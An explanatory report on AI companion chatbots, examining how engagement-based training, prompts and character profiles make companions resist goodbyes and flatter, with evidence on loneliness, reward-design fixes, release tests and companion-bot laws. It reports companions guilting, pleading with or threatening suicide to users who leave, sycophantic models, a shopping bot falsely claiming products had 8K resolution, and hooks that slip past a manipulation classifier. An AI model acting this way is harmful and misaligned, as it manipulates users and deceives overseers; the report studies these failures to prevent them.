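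*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) collected examples from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and never accepted her answer. Another participant's companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with somebody else. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened suicide. The study can't show how common such behavior is, because the sample was small and participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

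The second trait is that AI companionship has no natural endpoint. Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or their priorities change, but an AI companion can continue for as long as the company runs it. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions. They also point to a gentler ending in some Tamagotchi toys, whose digital pets grow up, find a partner and leave. Ilse could similarly retire when a new keeper arrives.

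Neither continuation nor retention can record this kind of good ending. Suppose a visitor starts talking to Ilse after a divorce, gradually makes new friends and no longer needs the app. A retention label counts that departure the same as one caused by boring replies. The harm in the first experiment was a minute or two of extra chat, but a reward based on return visits could train the model to discourage users from ever leaving for good.

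Researchers also disagree about what a healthy goodbye sounds like. Knox and colleagues suggest "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Chen and Hiniker list promises of constant availability among the behaviors that foster co-dependency, and Kaffee and colleagues treat such promises as strengthening one-sided bonds. The same sentence could therefore be a model answer in one test and a failure in another. Annotators need a rule for such promises. For Ilse, the safest goodbye probably mentions the loose step and leaves out tomorrow.

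### How much the audit reveals about training

De Freitas and colleagues studied the apps' messages without observing the rewards behind them, and they leave open whether the behavior came from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning. In their experiments, every tactic drew more messages than a plain farewell, so a label based on the number of further messages would probably favor all of them.

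The audit fits the theory less well. Of the five apps with manipulative replies, Chai had the lowest rate, although its researchers had published a detailed account of rewarding continuation. A reader who knew only the companies' published methods would have expected Chai to have the highest. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the published work was more than two years old by the time of the paper, and its best result for retention came from combining continuation with regenerations.

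The mix of tactics doesn't seem to come from strong optimization either. Fear of missing out drew by far the most messages, yet it appeared less than half as often as premature exit, which drew fewer than a third as many. Emotional neglect was the second most common tactic and the least effective. If apps had trained their characters mainly to get another message, fear of missing out should be common. People often say things like "You're leaving already?", so the characters may have learned these replies more by imitation than through reward. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because a reward can only strengthen replies that a model already writes, and Jessie's participants may differ from the apps' users.

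### Clinginess from instructions, fiction and profiles

A developer can simply tell a character to be clingy. A clear example is Ani, an animated girlfriend that xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes instructions that call Ani "codependent". Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* reports that an X user posted what they claimed were Ani's instructions, which described a girlfriend who was "CRAZY IN LOVE". *Grok Companion Ani*, a page on that user's website, TechDevNotes, says Ani can be "extremely jealous and possessive".

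The posted wording is that user's claim, but there is good evidence that written instructions exist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several personas, including Ani. The prompt for another persona, a conspiracy theorist, included an instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. Such instructions can make a model act jealous or inquisitive without any training on user signals, though xAI could have used both.

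Models may also learn to resist goodbyes from fiction. Knox and colleagues note that the text used to train language models presumably contains many jealous lovers. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's model on novels, and novelists have little to write about in an uneventful goodbye. A model trained on fiction may have learned that when one character tries to leave, another stops them.

Chatbots not designed for companionship can also be clingy. Knox and colleagues quote a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he didn't love his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Bing may have picked this up from fiction in its training data, or from other parts of its training.

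Companions sometimes act clingy because their character profiles call for it. Character.AI hosts a character called "possessive boyfriend", whose users presumably know what they are choosing. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on a book character with a mental illness, and the participant hadn't read the book. Training for character fidelity could make such a threat more likely, because it might suit the character. A developer who removed every engagement reward would still need a safety rule against suicide threats.

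Engagement can also shape the character profiles without changing the model. In a July 2025 column republished by TechCentral, Parmy Olson reports that Chai's character creators win digital coins for designing bots that keep users hooked. If clingy characters earn more, creators will make more of them. The audit may reflect a similar effect, because the researchers sampled popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. An app could therefore stop training on continuation and still fill its front page with characters that resist goodbyes.

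### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these causes, a team could vary each of them while keeping everything else the same:

| Possible cause | First version | Second version | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Annotators' judgments of quality | Continuation | The training |
| Fiction | Fine-tuning data without novels | The same amount of data with novels | The training |
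| Instructions | Neutral | Keep the user engaged | The prompt |
| Profile | Ilse | A jealous version of Ilse | The prompt |

This gives 16 combinations but needs only four trained models, because the instructions and profile can change without retraining. Each model would receive the same goodbyes, including some that clearly come from the user and some that could belong to the story. Judges who didn't know which model wrote a reply would mark whether the reply resisted the goodbye. About 200 independent replies per combination would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share that resist from 10% to 20%. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show whether a difference came from the reward or from one unusual run.

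If ordinary Ilse clung to visitors only after continuation training, even with neutral instructions and no novels, the reward would be the cause. If only jealous Ilse clung, and did so equally under both rewards, the profile would be enough to explain it. The reward and the profile could also reinforce each other. Continuation training might have little effect on ordinary Ilse but make jealous Ilse much clingier, and a test with a single profile would miss this.

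A much easier test would examine the reward alone. Irvine and colleagues released their models, along with user conversations and labels. A researcher could write a few hundred pairs of farewells, one plain and one with a hook, match them for length, and check which a continuation reward model scores higher. If it scored the hooks higher and a model trained on regenerations didn't, that would point to the continuation label as the cause. A company that uses best-of-N could also compare the farewells its reward model selected with those it discarded.

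No published study appears to have run the full comparison. The closest evidence on continuation is Pang and colleagues' experiment with BlenderBot, which didn't examine goodbyes. Han and colleagues' reward for hearts led their assistant to say goodbye too often rather than resist goodbyes.

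## Whether more engagement means users are better off

The main argument for training on engagement is that a visitor who talks to Ilse on twenty evenings a month presumably gets something out of it. Irvine and colleagues at Chai started from a similar assumption. Nie and colleagues at Meta treat a further message within ten minutes as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content", and cite the millions of people who use Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika as evidence of demand.

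Supporters can also argue that only users are well placed to judge their own enjoyment, since annotators can only guess at it. A company that disregards what adults choose to do has to substitute its own opinion of what is good for them. Meta follows this argument only partly, since its main reward comes from trained annotators and it then measures what users do in live tests.

Companions may also relieve loneliness. In interviews for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), Replika's chief executive and investors all suggested that people use the app because they are lonely and that it helps. About a fifth of Replika's app reviews mention loneliness, and those reviews average 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. But people whom the app didn't help may have stopped using it without writing a review.

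Critics accept that people often return to things they value, but argue that use can also rise for worse reasons. Suppose two visitors each talk to Ilse on twenty evenings. One enjoys a story after dinner, while the other has stopped seeing friends and feels guilty about leaving Ilse alone on the rock. Their retention labels are identical, so a gain in retention like the one Chai reported could reflect either kind of use. In the farewell experiments, a manipulative reply kept people chatting without making the chat more enjoyable.

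In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) question whether engagement should be a main objective. They argue that time spent and frequency of use can indicate a successful product while hiding a loss of human contact.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, who also led the research on goodbyes, has some of the best evidence for the benefits. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person, YouTube or their own thoughts. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 and was told to be creative and very talkative. Some of those who talked to it believed it was human.

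| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot was clearly better than doing nothing, but its advantage over YouTube is less certain. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, but the published test statistics imply a margin of error of almost five points on that difference. The comparison with talking to another person is even less precise, so the chatbot could be considerably better or worse than human company despite being described as "on par" with it.

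The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question. The results held when they included those people. In another experiment, a companion also reduced loneliness over a week of daily chats.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of such research, describes a less favorable comparison, in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. For someone who has nobody to text, though, it may be more realistic to compare the companion with doing nothing.

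### Why lonely users don't settle the question

Surveys often find that people who use AI for company are lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from the findings whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

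A survey that finds more loneliness among users of a companion app doesn't show that the app made them lonely. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try a companion, as do a fifth of the others, which makes 290 users. The companion cures the loneliness of 30 users and harms nobody. Afterwards, 120 of the 290 users are still lonely, or 41%, compared with 150 of the 710 non-users, or 21%. A survey would find that users are about twice as likely to be lonely, even though the companion only helped. A harmful companion could produce the same percentages, and so could a third factor, such as moving to a new town, that makes people both lonelier and more likely to download the app.

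In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for user-made characters. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used it mainly for other purposes, such as entertainment. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship there, and the researchers found no sign that it made up for their lack of human support.

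However, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, which supporters of engagement could reasonably cite. But the intensity score included questions about emotional connection and daily routine as well as time spent and the number of chatbots, so it measures something different from an app's message count. The association also disappeared among the 237 people who shared their chat histories.

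In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who used it more at the start tended to remain heavier users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The researchers attribute this link mainly to less time spent with other people in person. The estimated links are very small. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation higher would be expected to have well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

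Following people over time is better than surveying them once, but it doesn't settle the direction of cause and effect here. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as later well-being, so unhappiness could have led people to see less of their friends and talk more to characters. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and heavy users were less likely to return, although the researchers tried to correct for this in their analysis.

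### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

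Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16. Participants in this group also saw more people in person, and some said they asked friends or relatives for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

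The effect is small, participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group. But the result weakens the claim that people's choices reveal what is best for them, because these people chose to use AI every day and were slightly less lonely without it. They may still have made a sensible trade, since ChatGPT saves time.

The evidence about companion apps is indirect because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Two weeks without Ilse might lead a visitor to call a friend, or it might take away their only conversation of the day.

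### Making a model seek a relationship

The experiments most directly relevant to training varied the model's behavior rather than its availability. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in warmth. They set the warmth precisely with a steering vector, an adjustment to the numbers inside the model, without changing the model's instructions. The settings ran from −1, which was cold and formal, to +1, which had many emotional displays and claims of personal experience.

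In the main trial, 2,028 British adults had a 5-to-10-minute conversation with the model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model and either personal or political topics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on 100-point scales, and SD means standard deviation.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
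|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD, margin of error 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD, margin of error 0.06 |

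(Social health combines loneliness and social connectedness.)

Preferences collected in the first session showed an 11-point advantage for warmth, but more than half of it was gone by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like warmth later. People felt about 2.5 points better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, but this benefit also faded over the month.

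The +0.5 setting was the most popular, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship. The most intense setting was less popular. Training a model with a reward based on enjoyment would therefore not make it extremely warm, but could move it to the setting that produces the most attachment. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28.

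The results are mildly encouraging for Ilse, because participants came to like the colder versions more over the month. But among people who chose to say goodbye at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% of those with the other versions. Ilse's remark about the loose step is gruff but kinder than a formal dismissal.

The topic also made a small difference. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed politics. But they did no worse than a group who talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suggest that personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

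This trial is strong evidence that a model can become more appealing and create more attachment without improving users' lives. It is also evidence against large average harms from brief daily use. It can't show whether warmth increases retention, because the researchers scheduled the conversations. The models were general assistants without character profiles, so users may respond differently to affection in a story.

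### Heavy and vulnerable users

An average near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. If emotional health had fallen by one standard deviation in 4% of participants and stayed the same in everyone else, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error. This matters because a chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

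Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations rose over time while liking for the AI fell, which they describe as a sign of developing dependency. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because a quarter of people would show the pattern if both measures had drifted up or down at random. Sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

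The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who received a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also personal, it was about one more for every 11 people. Companion apps usually combine relationship-seeking behavior with personal conversations.

The effects of heavy use need separate evidence, because this trial didn't require anyone to talk for more than ten minutes a day. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT published in 2025, about a thousand people used ChatGPT by text or voice. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so this finding, like Gallup's, doesn't show whether heavier use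 led to these outcomes or the reverse. In the deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that the amount of daily use made no difference to the effect on loneliness, but people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break.

Heavy users also influence training more, because they supply more of the labels unless a developer limits how many each person can contribute. Without a limit, a model may learn mostly from the people for whom the link between use and well-being is most in doubt.

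### What the companies measured

Nie and colleagues describe conversations on Meta's platform as centered on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". But they assess progress by steerability, safety and engagement, and their published tables appear to contain no measure of users' well-being. They do track positive sentiment in the characters' replies, but this would rise if Ilse became more cheerful, even if her visitors were more miserable.

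Chai Research judged the models in its papers by engagement and retention. Its news page also presents retention as a goal and gives no figures on well-being. The team behind Ash, the mental health chatbot, came closer to measuring well-being by predicting whether users would gain an insight or express appreciation. But those are still judgments about a conversation, and a user who gains an insight may feel no better days later.

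These omissions leave the companies' main assumption untested, though their experiments were large enough to test it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in well-being takes about 1,600 survey answers per group, and Chai's 30-day tests had at least 10,000 users in each group. The survey would also have to reach people who had stopped using the app. Otherwise, it would miss visitors who left because Ilse made them miserable or because they had found someone else to talk to.

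## Training characters to flatter less and let users leave

A developer who wants Ilse to be honest about a poem and let users leave when they want to go to bed can change the labels, the preference pairs or the reward. They can also ask people for their judgments later, and refuse to release a model that discourages users from leaving. Lawmakers have begun to add pressure, although many of their rules cover what companies disclose to users rather than the goals they train models toward.

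### Labels that don't punish bedtime

The continuation label marks a reply as bad when the user stops writing. An obvious remedy is to delete the label once the user has said they are leaving, but it is easy to delete too few labels. Suppose Ilse's fourth reply finishes a good story, the visitor writes "Good night, Ilse", she answers, and the visitor logs off. If a reply counts as good only when the visitor sends at least two more messages, deleting the label on her fifth reply still leaves the fourth marked as bad, because the visitor sent only one message after it.

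A better rule leaves a reply unlabeled if the user says goodbye before its two-message window ends, because nobody knows how long the user would otherwise have stayed. Statisticians call this censoring, and use the same term when patients leave a medical trial early. The rule discards some real negative feedback, because bored users also say good night politely.

Even with the labels deleted, the reward model will score farewells using what it learned from the rest of the conversation, where users answer hooks and questions. It may still score Ilse's secret about the last keeper's log higher than her remark about the loose step, so the developer needs to replace the deleted labels with annotators' judgments. The live test of Ash, the mental health chatbot, offers some indirect support for not penalizing satisfying endings.

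Balancing positive and negative ratings within each type of conversation stops the reward model from favoring replies that look romantic. In the earlier example, 90% of ratings were positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation. If each type has 1,000 ratings, a developer can keep all 100 negative ratings from romantic role-play with 100 positive ones, and all 400 negative ratings from image generation with 400 positive ones. Half the ratings in each type are then positive, so romance no longer predicts a positive rating and Ilse gains nothing by flirting. This discards half the data, but the developer can instead keep every rating and give the over-represented ones less weight.

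The same treatment would suit goodbyes in data on heart reactions, which taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye for no reason.

### Pairs for farewells and disagreements

If the short farewell is preferred in every training pair, Ilse could learn to end every conversation early, and if criticism is always preferred, she could become contrary. Each lesson needs a second pair that shows when it doesn't apply.

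| Situation | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor needs to sleep | "Night. Mind the third step, it's loose." | "Night. Found something in the wall today." |
| The visitor asks how the second ship was lost | "Captain trusted his chart. It was wrong." | "Late now. Mind the step going down." |
| The poem's second verse is bad | "First verse holds. The second one leaks." | "Both verses are lovely. Read me more." |
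| Both verses are good | "Both verses hold. Leave them be now." | "First verse holds. The second one leaks." |

Every reply has seven words, so the model can't use length to tell which one is preferred. The line about the leaking verse is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so the right choice depends on the poem. Other pairs should vary the character too, since a sentimental keeper would say good night more tenderly but still not ask the visitor to stay.

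Farewells inside the story need their own preference pairs. The reply about the untied boat should be rejected when the user needs to sleep, but it may deserve to be preferred when the user's character is escaping the rock with a stolen lamp.

Flattery is harder to correct with preference pairs than a narrow fault, such as Meta's replies in the wrong language, because it can take many forms. For example, a model that has learned not to call a poem "lovely" can still flatter its author by calling them brave.

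### Adding a penalty for manipulation

If a company wants to keep some reward for continuation, it can subtract points for manipulative replies:

reward = quality + 0.5 × chance of an answer − λ × manipulation

Here a classifier scores manipulation from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the results for the plain farewell and the secret about the log.

| Reply | Quality | Chance of an answer | Manipulation | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.2 |
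|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Secret | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A farewell that contains the secret scores slightly higher than one that doesn't, but adding a penalty makes it score clearly lower. If 10% of the starting model's farewells contain the secret, training to the optimum with a β of 0.1 raises that share to 15% without the penalty and lowers it to 2% with it.

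The right λ depends on the other weights. If someone later doubles the weight on continuation to 1, the secret again outscores the plain farewell, 1.0 to 0.9, even though the penalty hasn't changed. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with GPT-4o.

Training also favors any hook that the classifier fails to recognize. With λ at 0.2, a farewell with the secret earns more reward than the plain one whenever its manipulation score is below 0.25. Suppose 9% of farewells contain the open secret, and 1% contain a quieter one, such as "Night. I'll leave his log on the table." The quiet version gets answered just as often, but the classifier scores it only 0.1, so its reward is 0.88, higher than the plain farewell's.

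One round of training raises the quiet version's share only from 1% to 1.4%. But if each of ten rounds starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the reference, the share reaches 18%. By then the open secret has disappeared, and the developers' chart would show the average manipulation score falling from 0.09 to 0.02, even though the share of farewells with a hook has nearly doubled.

Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot shifted from lying to discouraging travel in response to filtering. The best defense against such shifts is probably to have people label farewells from the current model and retrain the classifier on them before each round, keeping a second classifier out of training as a check. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties can also fail to prevent a shift if the model used to detect new tricks misses one.

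A simpler reward doesn't require a manipulation classifier at the end of a conversation. The developer sets the weight on continuation to zero once the visitor has said goodbye, so the plain farewell scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. The system only has to recognize a goodbye, which is much easier than recognizing manipulation. But continuation still earns reward before the goodbye, so the policy can gain by starting a new mystery just as the visitor begins to tire. A penalty would still be useful in that part of the conversation.

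Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreeing replies just enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every flattering reply would cancel the judges' bias and bring the share of flattery back from 65% to 20%. But this would penalize praise for a good poem just as much, so the classifier should look for *undeserved* praise, which is harder to detect.

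Penalties for flattery and for discouraging users from leaving are hard to apply to villains. A wrecker who flatters a shipwreck survivor to rob him is manipulating a character, and the user may be enjoying it. A classifier has to distinguish pressure on the survivor from pressure on the user.

### Asking later

People usually rate a reply before they know how things will turn out, and a chatbot can exploit this by raising their hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two ways of scoring a conversation:

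foresight score = average benefit over the outcomes the user expects

hindsight score = average benefit over the outcomes a simulator predicts

The chatbot can raise the foresight score by exaggerating, because its claims can change what the user expects. The simulator predicts the consequences of the user's decision without relying on those claims, so although its predictions may be wrong, the chatbot can't skew them by sounding optimistic.

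The researchers tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot saw the features of three products, and a customer who couldn't see them had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one condition it judged them immediately after the decision, and in the other it first learned the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 training pairs.

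With training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training with hindsight, it said that none of the televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of a small Llama model, both trained with DPO. They scored the benefit as −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

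| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In a survey at the end of the chat, users would have rated the two chatbots about equally. This is good evidence that the timing of a judgment can matter as much as its content. The effect on flattery was much smaller. On a separate sycophancy test where lower is better, the untrained model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 70.0%, and the model trained on hindsight feedback scored 66.7%.

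The same method is hard to apply to Ilse. A table can list whether a television has 8K resolution, but not whether a visitor should have stayed up to hear about the log. A simulator would have to predict how the visitor felt the next morning, and its predictions could easily reproduce the clichés of the fiction it was trained on.

Developers can instead ask real visitors. They could take a small random sample of conversations and ask each visitor the next day whether they were glad to have stayed as long as they did. There would be too few answers to label every reply, but developers could use them to train a model that predicts how visitors would answer, much as Ash's developers predict later outcomes from each reply. Asking again after several weeks also seems worthwhile, since the appeal of warmth faded over the month in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

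Even a late judgment can mislead, because a companion can change what someone wants. Liang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed and that the chatbot distorts only the user's predictions. But a visitor who has stopped seeing friends may be sincerely glad to have spent four hours with Ilse. Knox and colleagues distinguish serving a person's immediate desire from serving their wishes about their own desires. Their example is handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. Asking visitors whether they went to bed when they had planned to would get closer to those wishes than asking whether they enjoyed the evening.

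### Tests that can stop a release

These changes don't guarantee a good model, so the finished model needs tests that can block its release. To test farewells, a team can adapt De Freitas and colleagues' audit by sending several hundred goodbyes to many characters and counting the replies that resist the user's leaving. The goodbyes should follow both short and long conversations, and some should come from users whose stored memories show that they are lonely. The tester should also say goodbye a second time, to distinguish characters who tease once and then let the user go from those who keep pleading.

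If none of 200 replies resists a user's goodbye, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would affect thousands of people in a large app. Testing lonely users requires a separate sample at least that large.

The earlier test with the poem found in a bottle measures flattery as the difference in praise. Dependence takes longer to appear, so a team can measure it only during a gradual release. To do this, the team surveys randomly assigned users, including those who have left, about their sleep, their friends and how they feel when a conversation ends.

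The limits should be set before anyone sees the results. Limiting how much worse each version can be than the last isn't enough, because small increases add up. If Meta had allowed the share of goodbyes that characters resist to rise by one percentage point with each of its eight public releases, that share could have risen by eight points without any release failing the test.

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its evaluations and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. This commitment addresses the mistake it made with that update.

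Outside testing is still useful because companies' own accounts of their safeguards can be too favorable. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026, despite OpenAI's efforts to strengthen its protections. The rating concerned failures to direct teenagers in crisis to help, not flattery. The same article cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention". A farewell test would not detect this practice, because the messages come after the user has left.

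### Which laws reach the training goal

Requiring a company to disclose that a chatbot is an AI doesn't change what the chatbot is rewarded for. Ilse's app could tell every visitor that she is an AI and still train her to keep them talking. California's first companion law, SB 243, relies mainly on disclosure. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and a protocol for conversations about suicide. Users whom the company knows to be minors must also be reminded every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the law doesn't ban cliffhangers, guilt or flattery. The three-hour reminder would also do little about tactics that added only a minute or two to a chat.

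An earlier version of the law, described in a mid-2025 analysis by the California Legislature, included a ban on "reward systems that foster addictive engagement" and a requirement for independent audits. "Reward systems" probably meant rewards for users, such as points, and not the reward in reinforcement learning. The enacted law has neither provision.

The state's second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, brings back audits for services that allow children. From July 2027, a company must assess risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It must also turn off push notifications and memory across conversations by default. A new round of preference training could well count as a substantial modification, in which case the company would have to assess the result before release. But it must assess psychological harm only when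 that harm is *severe*, so an assessment could easily miss a version of Ilse who is merely reluctant to say good night. Digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts also imposed a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors, which is absent from the digest of the final version.

Other states have also begun to restrict techniques. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws passed by September 2026. All 12 require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten give minors extra protection, which generally includes "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. Connecticut goes further and forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California's governor vetoed a narrower bill of that type in 2025 (California Legislature, *Governor's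 Veto*, 2025).

New York has the most detailed bans. Its first companion law, from 2025, covered disclosure and safety protocols. Its second, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. Companies may offer these features to adults only after checking their age, so unverified adults get the same version as minors. The governor signed the law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

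| Banned feature | What it would mean for Ilse |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the companion is a human or living character, or has human emotions | She could hardly exist |
| Flattery or sycophancy | She couldn't call a bad poem lovely |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | She couldn't say it leaks, or that she is used to being left |
| Personal information from an earlier session | She couldn't remember the visitor's divorce |
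| Encouraging secrecy or isolation | She couldn't tell a visitor to keep their talks from a parent |
| Engagement that overrides safety guardrails | She couldn't keep a suicidal visitor talking instead of giving a crisis line |

It would therefore be unlawful for the model to give a minor either the flattering verdict on the poem or the honest one in Ilse's voice. The law is much stricter about role-play than about engagement. Its engagement clause covers only outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the safety guardrails, so a company could apparently still train on continuation if those guardrails stayed in effect and the model avoided the other eleven features.

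Besides fines of up to $25,000 per violation, the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company that trained a reward model on such data could lose that model and perhaps the character model trained against it.

China has tried to regulate design goals more directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services that would forbid providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The rules would also require companion services to let users leave easily. Enforcing the ban would require evidence of a provider's goals. A company that trained its model to get more messages from users might say it was aiming for enjoyment, so the most useful evidence would probably be its labels, its reward weights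 and the release tests it chose to ignore.

### Objections to the bans

In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, a filing for a technology trade group, Sepe (2026) called the New York bill's definitions vague and subjective and warned that the bill would discourage useful AI for young people. The complaint about vagueness is fair in the case of flattery, which the enacted law bans without defining. The attorney general can issue regulations, and a comparison like the one with the poem would be a reasonable place to start.

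The law's breadth is another concern. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The final version exempts customer service and several kinds of work tool, but some of these exemptions apply only if the product can't discuss anything else. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, concludes that the law can reach general-purpose assistants. Brinsa describes a narrower concern in the sponsor's memo, about chatbots that feign sadness when young users put them aside, which is the emotional neglect tactic from the farewell audit.

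The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy institute, objects to the whole approach. In its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective rules, but advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", repeat the "addiction" narrative or regulate time limits. Ambrose prefers parental controls, an optional setting that marks a device as a child's, and more research, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws.

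The month-long trial found no average harm from brief daily use, which gives some support to the warning about addiction. The objection to rules about sycophancy is weaker, because developers can measure sycophancy and have already released a model with too much of it. Parental controls can reduce the flattery a child hears by limiting time with a character, but they don't change the character's training or make it more honest.

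Supporters of stronger rules want Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, and that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments. A duty of care would avoid New York's problem of listing banned sentences, but it would also leave developers less certain about what they may train.

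### Character.AI's lawsuits and sale

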